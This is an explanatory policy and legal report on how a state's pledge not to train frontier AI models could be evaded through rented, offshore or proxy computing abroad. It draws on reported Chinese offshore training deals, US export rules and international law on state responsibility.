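# How a state's pledge on frontier AI training can cover rented, offshore and proxy computing

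## What does a national pledge on AI training leave out?

A national pledge on AI training is a government's promise to other governments that it will not build the most powerful AI models, or will build them only on terms they have all accepted. No treaty with such a promise is in force. The idea comes from proposals for agreements on advanced AI and for a shared international project to develop it, in which the promise would be one condition of joining. Much of the difficulty with such a pledge is that training can take place abroad. People directing a training run need only a network connection to the machines, so a country can host no large training runs and still end up with the models.

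Imagine that state A has promised that no frontier training run (for now, one of the largest of its day) will take place in A. A company there employs a hundred engineers who want to train a large model. The company sets up a subsidiary in state B, where registration is quick, and the subsidiary rents a data center in state C for several months. A cloud company from state D owns and runs the machines in C and bills the subsidiary. The engineers work from A throughout. They send code and data over the network, monitor the run and restart it when it fails. At the end they download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to use the model, and give a copy to a ministry in A.

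A has kept its promise as worded, because the computing happened in C. Inspectors could visit every data center in A and find no trace of it. A small company is registered in B, C hosts a building full of foreign-owned machines, and D is home to a firm that sold a service abroad. None of these three states has promised anything. Yet the ministry has the same file it would have if the machines were in A. Changing "in A" to "by A" would help only a little, since a private company's subsidiary did the training and the government can describe the ministry as a customer. A drafter could tie the promise to ownership, control or benefit instead, but each of these would also leave gaps.

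### How large is a frontier training run?

Training a model means feeding it a lot of data and adjusting its weights slightly after each batch so that its next answers are better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the advance toward AI far beyond human ability. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including the later rounds in which a developer refines a finished model.

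Training runs are usually measured by compute, the amount of computation that goes into them. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the whole run, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine computes. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of eight proposed AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that a treaty can set its limit in either unit.

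Nvidia's H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its rated speed. At that speed, sixteen of them perform about 10^22 FLOP in a week. Chips in real runs spend part of their time waiting. At half the rated speed, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 23,400 H100s for 100 days. Customers do place even larger orders. The Chinese company Tencent has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

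An agreement would define a frontier training run as one that uses more than a set number of FLOP, but proposals differ widely on the number. Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, sets its threshold at 10^27, a thousand times higher. The first limit would prohibit a training run like that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the second is far too high to cover it. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

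A count of operations is only a rough measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, and that substantial danger may come from refining or running an existing model. In response, Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for refinement. They also count operations in two ways and use the higher total, so a developer can't reduce the figure by switching to a less precise number format.

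Computing is even harder to count when a training run is split across countries. Suppose the company in A divides a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP evenly among data centers in three countries. Each site performs about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below a limit of 10^26, so only someone who adds up all three can tell that the run breaks the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies spreading training across reporting boundaries as one way around existing thresholds, and finds that regulators who use such thresholds depend on the developers' own figures.

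### Owning machines and renting them

A company that wants 23,400 chips can buy them. The hardware then crosses borders with customs papers, and the buyer needs a building with enough power and cooling. If it has no such building, it can rent room in someone else's. Under this arrangement, called colocation, the landlord supplies the floor space, electricity and cooling, and the tenant installs its own servers.

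A company can also rent computing hardware instead of owning it. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a cloud provider rents out raw computing, storage and networking, and the customer runs its own software on them from anywhere with an internet connection. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that cloud providers generally deny monitoring what their customers run, although they have the technical means to do so. Some capacity is sold through resellers, which buy it from a provider in bulk and sell it under their own contracts, so the provider may not know who the reseller's customers are.

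Under earlier US guidance, a firm that could not lawfully receive an advanced chip could still lawfully rent the use of one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of these chips, used to advise that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts.

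Rented compute is capacity that a customer pays to use over a network but does not own. For example, a software firm in A might book 2,000 chips from a cloud provider in C for six weeks and pay by the hour. Offshore compute is hardware that a firm or agency of the pledging state owns or controls in another state, as when A's telephone company builds its own data center in C because electricity costs less there. Proxy compute is capacity that a nominally separate party holds or rents for the pledging state's benefit. A trading company in B with two employees and no visible tie to A might rent a cluster with money from A's defence ministry and pass the trained model's weights to A.

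These categories overlap. The run in the opening example used compute rented through a subsidiary that the company openly owned. If the company had put the shares in a friend's name, the run would have used proxy compute as well. Tan lists several ways a customer can defeat a provider's checks: shell companies that hide the real owner, workloads spread over several clusters, and private networks that mask where the user logs in. Tan is writing about Chinese firms and American controls, but a company in a friendly country could use all of these methods to break its own government's pledge.

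### Why would members of a joint project care?

A joint project here means one in which several governments finance and oversee the development of advanced AI and admit other states on conditions. A state that applies, the entrant, would give something up in return for a share in the results. Forethought's note has one of the more concrete designs. Nine founding members, with the United States holding 52 percent of the votes, would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Members would share profits in proportion to their investment and would "agree to ban all frontier training runs outside of the project". The note describes itself as work in progress and says many of its specifics will probably be wrong.

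No such project exists. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found that the popular phrase "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, is used for five different concepts. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests that middle powers such as Canada, Japan and the EU pool the costs of frontier development. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) cites Intelsat, the organization that set up the global satellite communications system, as proof that governments can build a strategic technology together. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution for AI standards and verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that their statement is not binding and creates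 no agency, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

If governments did build one, a member's hidden run abroad would hurt the others by leaving the project less time to deal with dangerous systems. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on developing AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, so that it could slow down or stop for a few months when a system looked dangerous, with no rival close behind. A member that secretly trained its own model in C would also go on collecting profits, influencing the project's decisions and buying the frontier chips that membership entitles it to, and its engineers might use the project's methods in the rival model.

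While the project moves at full speed, its own runs would probably be so much larger that a single hidden run would produce only a weaker model. That difference is much less reassuring once the project pauses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A hidden program that starts somewhat behind would have the same chance to catch up.

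Neither draft settles whether the run in C is covered. Forethought's treaty text has member countries agree to train above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval and under its oversight. It does not specify whether a private company's run counts as the country's, or whether it matters that the machines are abroad. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closer, since each party promises to conduct no training run above the limit and to permit none by "any entity within its jurisdiction". This plainly covers private companies. But "jurisdiction" is not among the draft's twenty definitions, and lawyers for A could argue that a subsidiary registered in B and computing in C is outside A's jurisdiction.

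### A promise about oneself and a refusal to others

State A's pledge covers its own companies and agencies. A state that controls the supply of chips can instead refuse State A the use of them. Nearly all existing rules on cross-border access to advanced computing are refusals of this kind, and the main ones are American.

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever the subsidiary is located (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). In November, BIS reversed its position on rented computing by introducing a worldwide licence requirement for controlled chips in data centers that give such companies more than a set amount of capacity, directly or through an intermediary (National Law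 Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November.

If A were one of the listed countries, and the machines in C held enough American-controlled chips, the run in the opening example would now need a US licence. The American rule applies according to the parent company's country, so it can cover training abroad that A's pledge did not. Adding signatories would not turn the rule into a working pledge, because it places no limit on American training. It also waives a separate licence requirement for chips bound for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries when the end user has its headquarters in the United States, on condition of monthly reports.

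It also screens for the wrong customers. Forethought's founding members include Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, none of which is a target of the American controls. If a Dutch company rented 50,000 chips in C, the checks required by the new rule would establish only that the company had no Chinese or similarly restricted owner, not whether the Netherlands had promised to forgo the training run.

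A supplier state can also loosen its export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the conditions include a requirement that the importer vet its own customers so that no barred party uses the chips remotely. Tan describes how Washington suspended another set of expanded controls partly in exchange for access to Chinese rare earths. A government that had given a pledge to its partners could not trade it away without breaking it. The pledge would also apply regardless of who made the chips. American export law may not reach a data center in C full of Chinese processors, but a training run by A there would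 still break A's pledge.

A treaty can contain both kinds of rule. The draft by Scher and colleagues binds each party's own training and also denies AI chips to states that stay out. Koopmanschap and Barten find that, of the eight proposals they compare, only this one restricts cloud access for non-parties, and only two would require compute providers to identify their customers. The cloud restriction keeps non-parties off members' machines but does not stop a member from renting a non-party's. This gap would matter little if nearly every state joined, as Scher and colleagues want, because C would then have made the same promise as A and would have to stop the run on its own soil. But a joint project with nine founding members would leave most possible host states outside.

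## How much AI computing is already rented or placed abroad?

Some of those possible host states already sell computing to foreign customers on a large scale. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese technology groups have been the biggest clients of data centers in Southeast Asia. Nearly all the public evidence about this trade concerns China, because US controls on chip sales gave officials, journalists and think tanks a reason to look there. The Chinese companies broke no pledge, since China has made none about training abroad, and US law allowed most of the rentals at the time. Tan, writing six months before the November 2026 rule, calls them "perfectly legal". But these rentals show what a company in a pledging state could arrange.

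### From hard drives to a lease of 100,000 chips

In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Huang and Lin, 2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which might have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer that the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. Its staff had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program because they expected large changes to be difficult once the data had left China. The engineers brought back only several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters.

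The company had first used this data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began stricter audits of who was using their chips. Late that year the data center's provider asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. This replaced an openly owned subsidiary with something close to proxy compute, and anyone who checked only where the customer was registered would have found a local firm. Malaysia's government was still verifying the story a week after it came out, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

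INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, had a simpler arrangement. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that the company was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100, through a data center in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that the hardware was 32 racks rented from an Indonesian firm, or 2,304 chips at 72 per rack. INF Tech was not on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist.

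Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were also training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers by late 2025, according to two people quoted in *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Chinese companies typically leased the data centers from non-Chinese owners, who also operated them. The sources said offshore training had increased steadily after April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

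ByteDance reportedly obtained B200s, a Blackwell model, through a cloud partner in Malaysia, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. Another of its suppliers, Aolani Cloud in Singapore, planned to borrow money for Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. Bankers began reconsidering the loan after the November rule, while Aolani said it was working to remain compliant, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

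In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, Tan reports. Its deal with Oracle for 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia was reportedly a five-year lease. Oracle cancelled that deal in early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

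The evidence on Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is thinner. The White House said that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot later held talks about renting capacity in Europe, and that one source said the talks covered clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells. Moonshot wanted the European capacity for inference, or running a finished model for its users. A pledge about training would not cover that use, although the same chips can also train models.

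Some Chinese companies have rented computing in the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole* relays a report that ByteDance used Oracle's Nvidia chips there. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times say that, since the new rule, Chinese AI companies have been exploring data centers in the United States and Europe through local entities with no obvious tie to China. They consider this risky and expect clusters big enough to train new models to be hard to find.

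These deals differ greatly in size. Analysts compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5. The table below shows how long each cluster would take to reach three of the proposed limits if the renter used all of it for one training run at half its rated speed. The reports do not specify the chips, so the estimates are based on eight H100s per Malaysian server and B200s for the Oracle lease.

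| Cluster | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 servers, Malaysia | 2,400 | 10 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 5,750 | 4 days | 13 months | 11 years |
| Tencent, Japanese provider | 37,500 | 15 hours | 62 days | 21 months |
| Tencent and Oracle (cancelled) | 250,000 | 2 hours | 9 days | 94 days |

Tan argues that INF Tech's chips were enough to refine frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones, which is true for the very largest runs. But INF Tech had about a quarter of the chips needed to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and it could have reached the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose in less than a week. At Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP, only the Oracle lease would have allowed a run of ordinary length. Whether rented compute threatens a pledge therefore depends heavily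 on the limit negotiators choose.

### Machines that Chinese companies own abroad

Chinese companies have also tried to build their own capacity in Southeast Asia. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

ByteDance and Alibaba applied for US permission to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in those three countries. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would have roughly matched ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute that Chinese companies were then renting. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to a US House of Representatives disclosure on 19 November 2026. The two companies were prepared to own that much offshore compute but needed American permission, which a company from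 a country that is free to buy the chips would not need.

Outsiders often find it hard to distinguish who owns computing from who uses it. ChinaTalk, using data from the research group Epoch AI, finds that about 94 percent of the tracked overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Two belong to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital backs. ChinaTalk describes the tenants only as "likely Chinese". DayOne attributes 69 percent of its revenue to an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk infers that this is ByteDance. The inference is plausible, but even at the biggest sites, outsiders are identifying the user from the landlord's description of a customer in its accounts.

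### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is the most prominent suspected intermediary. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and at one point it was due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity from Bridge in Malaysia, according to ChinaTalk. The US Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation.

The main allegation, which Hindustan Times attributes to people familiar with the situation, is that Megaspeed built data centers in Southeast Asia and arranged for billions of dollars' worth of top Nvidia chips to go on to China. Business Standard also says the company is suspected of helping to divert chips, and notes that the Commerce Department has drawn criticism for leaving it off the Entity List. A confirmed investigation shows that prosecutors take the suspicion seriously, but it doesn't prove the unnamed sources' claims.

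How a pledge would apply depends on where the chips were used. If someone smuggled them into China, any training on them took place there, and even a pledge by China limited to its own territory would cover it. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and a Chinese company used them through Megaspeed, they were proxy compute. Public accounts of the case often mention both possibilities together.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A widely used estimate of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is 670,000. The similarity is a coincidence, since the two estimates count different chips.

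### How much do Chinese companies rent in total?

The figure of 670,000 is the floor in King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and comes from deals reported in the press. For the ceiling, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services left about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that American frontier developers use left 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduced that to about 9 million. This ceiling covers everything that was available for anyone to rent, so it is weak evidence of how much Chinese customers rented. King thinks the true amount is probably near the floor if the press reports are accurate, but stresses that nobody knows it.

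*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in Washington, relies on King's lower bound for its claim that remote access could increase China's compute by at least 60 percent in 2026. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, instead estimates remote access as a share of China's AI computing capacity. It expects that share to reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Business Standard reports, citing Nikkei Asia.

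Rented compute can be measured as a share of the total or as an increase over the rest. A share s of the total is an increase of s/(1 − s), so a quarter of the total is an increase of 33 percent, and a third is an increase of 50 percent. IAPS' figure for 2026, an increase of 60 percent, is equivalent to a share of 37.5 percent. That is higher than the other estimate, but by less than a direct comparison of 60 percent with 25 percent suggests.

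The remaining gap arises mostly because the Institute for Progress credits China with over three times as much non-rented compute as IAPS does. Dividing IAPS's 670,000 rented H100-equivalents by 0.6 gives about 1.1 million from all other sources. The Institute for Progress counts 1 million rented in 2026 out of a total of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study, which leaves 3.6 million from other sources. Its rented share is therefore 22 percent, which is somewhat below the "quarter" in the press and smaller than IAPS's share, even though it counts more rented compute.

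ChinaTalk has published two estimates of the share of China's AI computing that is accessed remotely, and the later one is much lower. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and remote access, and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Remote access accounted for 1.03 million, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. To estimate it, the author assigned a range of possible sizes to each known or reported cluster, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and ran a simulation that drew values at random from those ranges. He called this part of the work "the mother of all uncertainties". A ChinaTalk colleague made a separate estimate of the total, based on how much computing Chinese models would need, and also got 2.8 million. The colleague warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened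 to cancel out. Because the Chinese models' needs were used to check only the total, the match does little to confirm the remote-access figure.

In November, ChinaTalk estimated with a new model that remote access provides about a fifth of China's compute. It counted roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents in rented clusters large enough for frontier training, more than its April estimate for all rented compute. The rented share must therefore have fallen since April because the new model gives China far more compute from other sources. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

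| Estimate | Rented, in millions of H100-equivalents | Total, in millions | Share of the total | Addition to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2026 | 0.67 | 1.8 (implied) | 37.5% | 60% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 37% | 58% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026, in ServerNews | 1.0 | 4.6 | 22% | 28% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027, in ServerNews | 2.8 | 8.8 | 32% | 47% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, large clusters only | 1.2 | 3.6 (implied) | 33% | 50% |

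The central estimates for 2026 all fall between 0.67 and 1.2 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysts draw on many of the same news reports, and some of those reports concern deals that have not gone ahead. Oracle's cancelled lease alone could have accounted for 250,000. The 2027 forecast predates the US rule, which may prevent much of the forecast growth. Cloud companies could settle the question from their own records, but when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what percentage of their compute serves Chinese companies, none would answer.

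If 1.2 million H100-equivalents were all used for training for 100 days at half speed, they would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for fifty runs of 10^26 or five of 10^27. In practice, the chips are split among many customers, and a good part of this capacity is used to run finished models for users. According to the April article, Chinese companies probably cannot use the pool for large-scale training at all, because signals take too long to travel that far. This objection is weak, because during training the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the data center, and the distant engineers only send instructions and check results. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models this way, and ChinaTalk's November estimate treats the large rented clusters as usable for frontier work.

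Chinese law is a firmer constraint. It bars technology companies from moving private data out of the country, so customizing a model with a local client's data has to happen in China, industry insiders told the Financial Times.

### DeepSeek and training at home

DeepSeek trained its models in China, according to the same Financial Times report. It had built a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the US export bans and was working with Huawei, which had stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek has since been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. A country with enough hardware at home can thus support at least some advanced developers without foreign data centers. However, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, believes from a recent analysis that the latest models of DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers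 show signs of Blackwell chips. If he is right, DeepSeek either rented those chips or used smuggled ones.

China has domestic sites large enough for frontier training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions used above, these could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. But other companies would struggle without foreign capacity. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

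The data centers that served these companies remain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Bloomberg found that Asia has had spare computing capacity since the November rule. Customers from countries outside the US restrictions can rent it, and they could include companies whose governments had promised not to train frontier models.

### Countries other than China

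Most countries have much less computing of their own than China. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China has 15 percent, and all other countries together have 10 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

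Renting is also the usual way to get compute, even for the leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI. A company in Germany or the Netherlands that wanted to train a frontier model would probably rent too, and probably from an American supplier, so an order for thousands of chips abroad would look like normal business.

These figures do not measure how many companies in each country already train abroad. If a Dutch company rents computing from Microsoft, the machines are American-owned whether they are in Amsterdam or Virginia, and only Microsoft's records would show where the training took place.

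## When does a state answer for work done outside its territory?

Suppose such records came out and showed the other members of a joint project that a company from A had trained a frontier model in C. They would ask whether A had the power to stop the run and whether A had broken its promise. International law treats these as separate questions, and a state can easily have the power to regulate something without being responsible for it.

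### Making law and enforcing it

A state may make laws about what its own nationals do anywhere. Many countries, for example, prosecute citizens who bribe officials abroad. But a state's police and inspectors may act in another state only with that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice distinguished making laws from enforcing them in the 1927 *Lotus* case. It held that a state may not exercise its power on foreign soil unless some rule permits it, but it left states wide freedom to legislate about events abroad.

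A's parliament could therefore make it a crime for A's citizens and companies to take part in an unapproved frontier training run anywhere. Prosecutors could charge an engineer when she came home, fine the parent company and demand any contracts and logs it kept in A. They couldn't enter the data center in C, copy its records or switch off its machines unless C agreed.

In the opening example, A would hardly need a law about conduct abroad, because the engineers sit in A and send their commands from there. A can regulate them as it regulates anyone else on its territory. The company could weaken A's control by moving the engineers to C. A could still regulate its own citizens there on the basis of their nationality, but an engineer who is a citizen of C and works for a subsidiary registered in B has no direct tie to A.

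### Acts that count as the state's own

The rules on responsibility are in the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard most of them as customary law, which binds all states.

A person's conduct is not attributable to a state just because the person is its national. The Commission's commentary explains that a wider rule would make governments responsible for people who act entirely on their own account. For a private company's training run in C to count as A's act, there must therefore be a closer link to A than the company's nationality.

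Article 4 covers the state's organs, which include ministries, armed forces and local governments. If A's defence ministry rents 20,000 chips in C, the training run is A's act, even though the rental is an ordinary commercial contract. A can't avoid this by giving the ministry's research agency a separate legal personality. A would also answer for the run if the agency had disobeyed orders, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority while acting in an official capacity.

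When a body outside the government holds public powers, Article 5 treats its use of them as the state's act. The commentary gives the example of a railway company with its own police. The policing counts as the state's conduct, but selling tickets does not. Similarly, if A's national AI institute had legal power to license models, A would answer for its licensing decisions, but probably not for a model the institute trained to sell.

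Article 8 is the main rule for private companies. It covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case on control concerns the contras, rebels whom the United States supported against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice found that even heavy subsidies did not make the United States responsible for everything the contras did. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the violations took place. A later tribunal, in the *Tadić* case, accepted a looser test of overall control, but the Commission points out that the tribunal was deciding a different legal question.

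By this standard, A could give a company cheap loans, buy its models and praise it in public without becoming responsible for its training runs. Instructions are a separate ground for responsibility and may be easier to prove. If the ministry in the opening example had ordered this particular model, with a set size and a delivery date, the company would have been acting on A's instructions when it trained the model. Buying a copy after the run was over would not count as an instruction to train it. The weights would be the same either way, so the other members would need to see the contract or the messages that led up to it.

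State-owned companies fall under the same rule. When Iran's national oil company seized property, a claims tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals have held states responsible where a government used its control of a company to achieve a particular result. If A's state telephone company built a cluster in C because power is cheap there, it would probably be acting for itself. If a minister told its board to build the cluster and train a model there, A would be responsible.

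Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another state to break its obligations, and one of the Commission's examples is "knowingly providing an essential facility or financing the activity in question". A data center could well be an essential facility. But the helping state must know the circumstances and intend to assist the breach, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helper did it. C has made no pledge, so it could knowingly host A's secret run without being responsible under Article 16. If C had made the same promise, it would be responsible only if its government had helped on purpose, and a private landlord's lease would not be enough.

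These are default rules, and states can agree on others. According to the commentary, a state isn't responsible for conduct outside the listed cases unless it has given a specific undertaking or guarantee. A pledge could be such an undertaking. For example, State A could agree to answer for every frontier training run carried out by a company that its nationals control, even if no official knew of the run.

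A pledge could also cover a run split among three countries, none of which hosts enough computing to pass the limit. Article 15 recognizes breaches that consist of a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". Once enough acts have occurred to amount to a breach, the breach dates from the first one. To use this rule, negotiators would have to set the limit for the whole run, because a limit for each data center would not count the computing done elsewhere.

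### A duty to prevent

A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent what private people do. In the Commission's example, a host state is not responsible for a crowd's seizure of an embassy, but it is responsible if it failed to take the steps needed to protect the building. The usual standard is due diligence, which requires reasonable efforts with the means available but does not require the state to succeed.

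A state owes due diligence only where a rule requires it to prevent something. Treaties require states to protect embassies, but no general rule of international law forbids training a large model, so C has no duty to stop the run. A has such a duty only if the pledge creates one. If A pledges only that it "will not train" frontier models, its lawyers could argue that the pledge covers only A's organs.

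Even a clear duty to prevent would leave some runs unpunished. Suppose A bans unapproved runs abroad, makes companies report large rentals and investigates the rumours it hears. If one company lies and finishes its run, A has probably done what due diligence requires. The other members now face a rival model but have no claim against A. They could insist on a guarantee instead, so that any unapproved run by A's companies is a breach however careful A was. That would be a much harder promise to make, since A can't inspect the data centers where the breach would take place.

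### Whose company is a foreign subsidiary?

A's law can apply to A's nationals abroad, but the company that rents the machines may not be one of them. The International Court of Justice (1970) set out the traditional rule on a company's nationality in *Barcelona Traction*. Barcelona Traction was formed under Canadian law, and its subsidiaries supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium brought a claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it said owned 88 percent of the company. The Court rejected the claim because the company was Canadian, and only Canada could claim for harm done to it.

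The Court treated a company as a national of the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. Some governments also require a head office or a majority of the shares to be in their country before they will protect a company, but the Court found that no such test had won general acceptance. Under this rule, the subsidiary in the opening example is a national of B, even if the parent in A owns every share, so a law that A applies to "our nationals anywhere" would not cover it.

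*Barcelona Traction* is a weaker obstacle than it first appears, because the Court was deciding which state may bring a claim for an injured company and did not have to settle who may regulate a company's conduct. The Court also accepted that judges may look behind a company's separate identity, among other reasons "to prevent the evasion of legal requirements or of obligations". A subsidiary that exists only to get around A's pledge would be a good candidate for this, unlike an ordinary subsidiary with its own staff and customers.

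Governments have often used other tests when they needed to. The Court described how, in both world wars, they ignored the formal nationality of companies to seize enemy property. The American chip guidance of May 2026 uses the location of the headquarters. A can always regulate the parent, which is its own national and is on its territory. It could forbid the parent to fund a frontier run, lend engineers to it or vote its shares in favour of it.

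Rules based on ownership are hard to apply when the owner is hard to identify. Belgium told the Court that a Belgian company called Sidro owned most of Barcelona Traction's shares, but the share register in Canada listed many of them under American nominees. Others were bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. The Court said it can be very difficult to prove which economy an investment really belongs to. A company that wants to hide a training run can arrange its shares the same way.

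### What the weapons treaties require

Two arms treaties already aim to stop private people from doing abroad what their governments have given up. Both open with a promise that binds the state itself. Each party to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop biological weapons, so a state would break the treaty by developing them in a government laboratory abroad, just as it would at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) makes a similar promise, but the two treaties differ in their clauses on private people.

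Article IV of the BWC, reproduced in NTI's *BTWC Text*, requires each party to prohibit and prevent the banned work within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". "Control" here means control by the state, so Article IV would cover the subsidiary's run in C if A's government directed it, even on rented machines in someone else's building. If the subsidiary were an ordinary private firm, its parent would control it and A would not. "Jurisdiction" might extend the duty further, because a state has jurisdiction over its nationals abroad as well as over its territory. But a government could read the word narrowly to mean only territory, and the subsidiary is B's national in any case.

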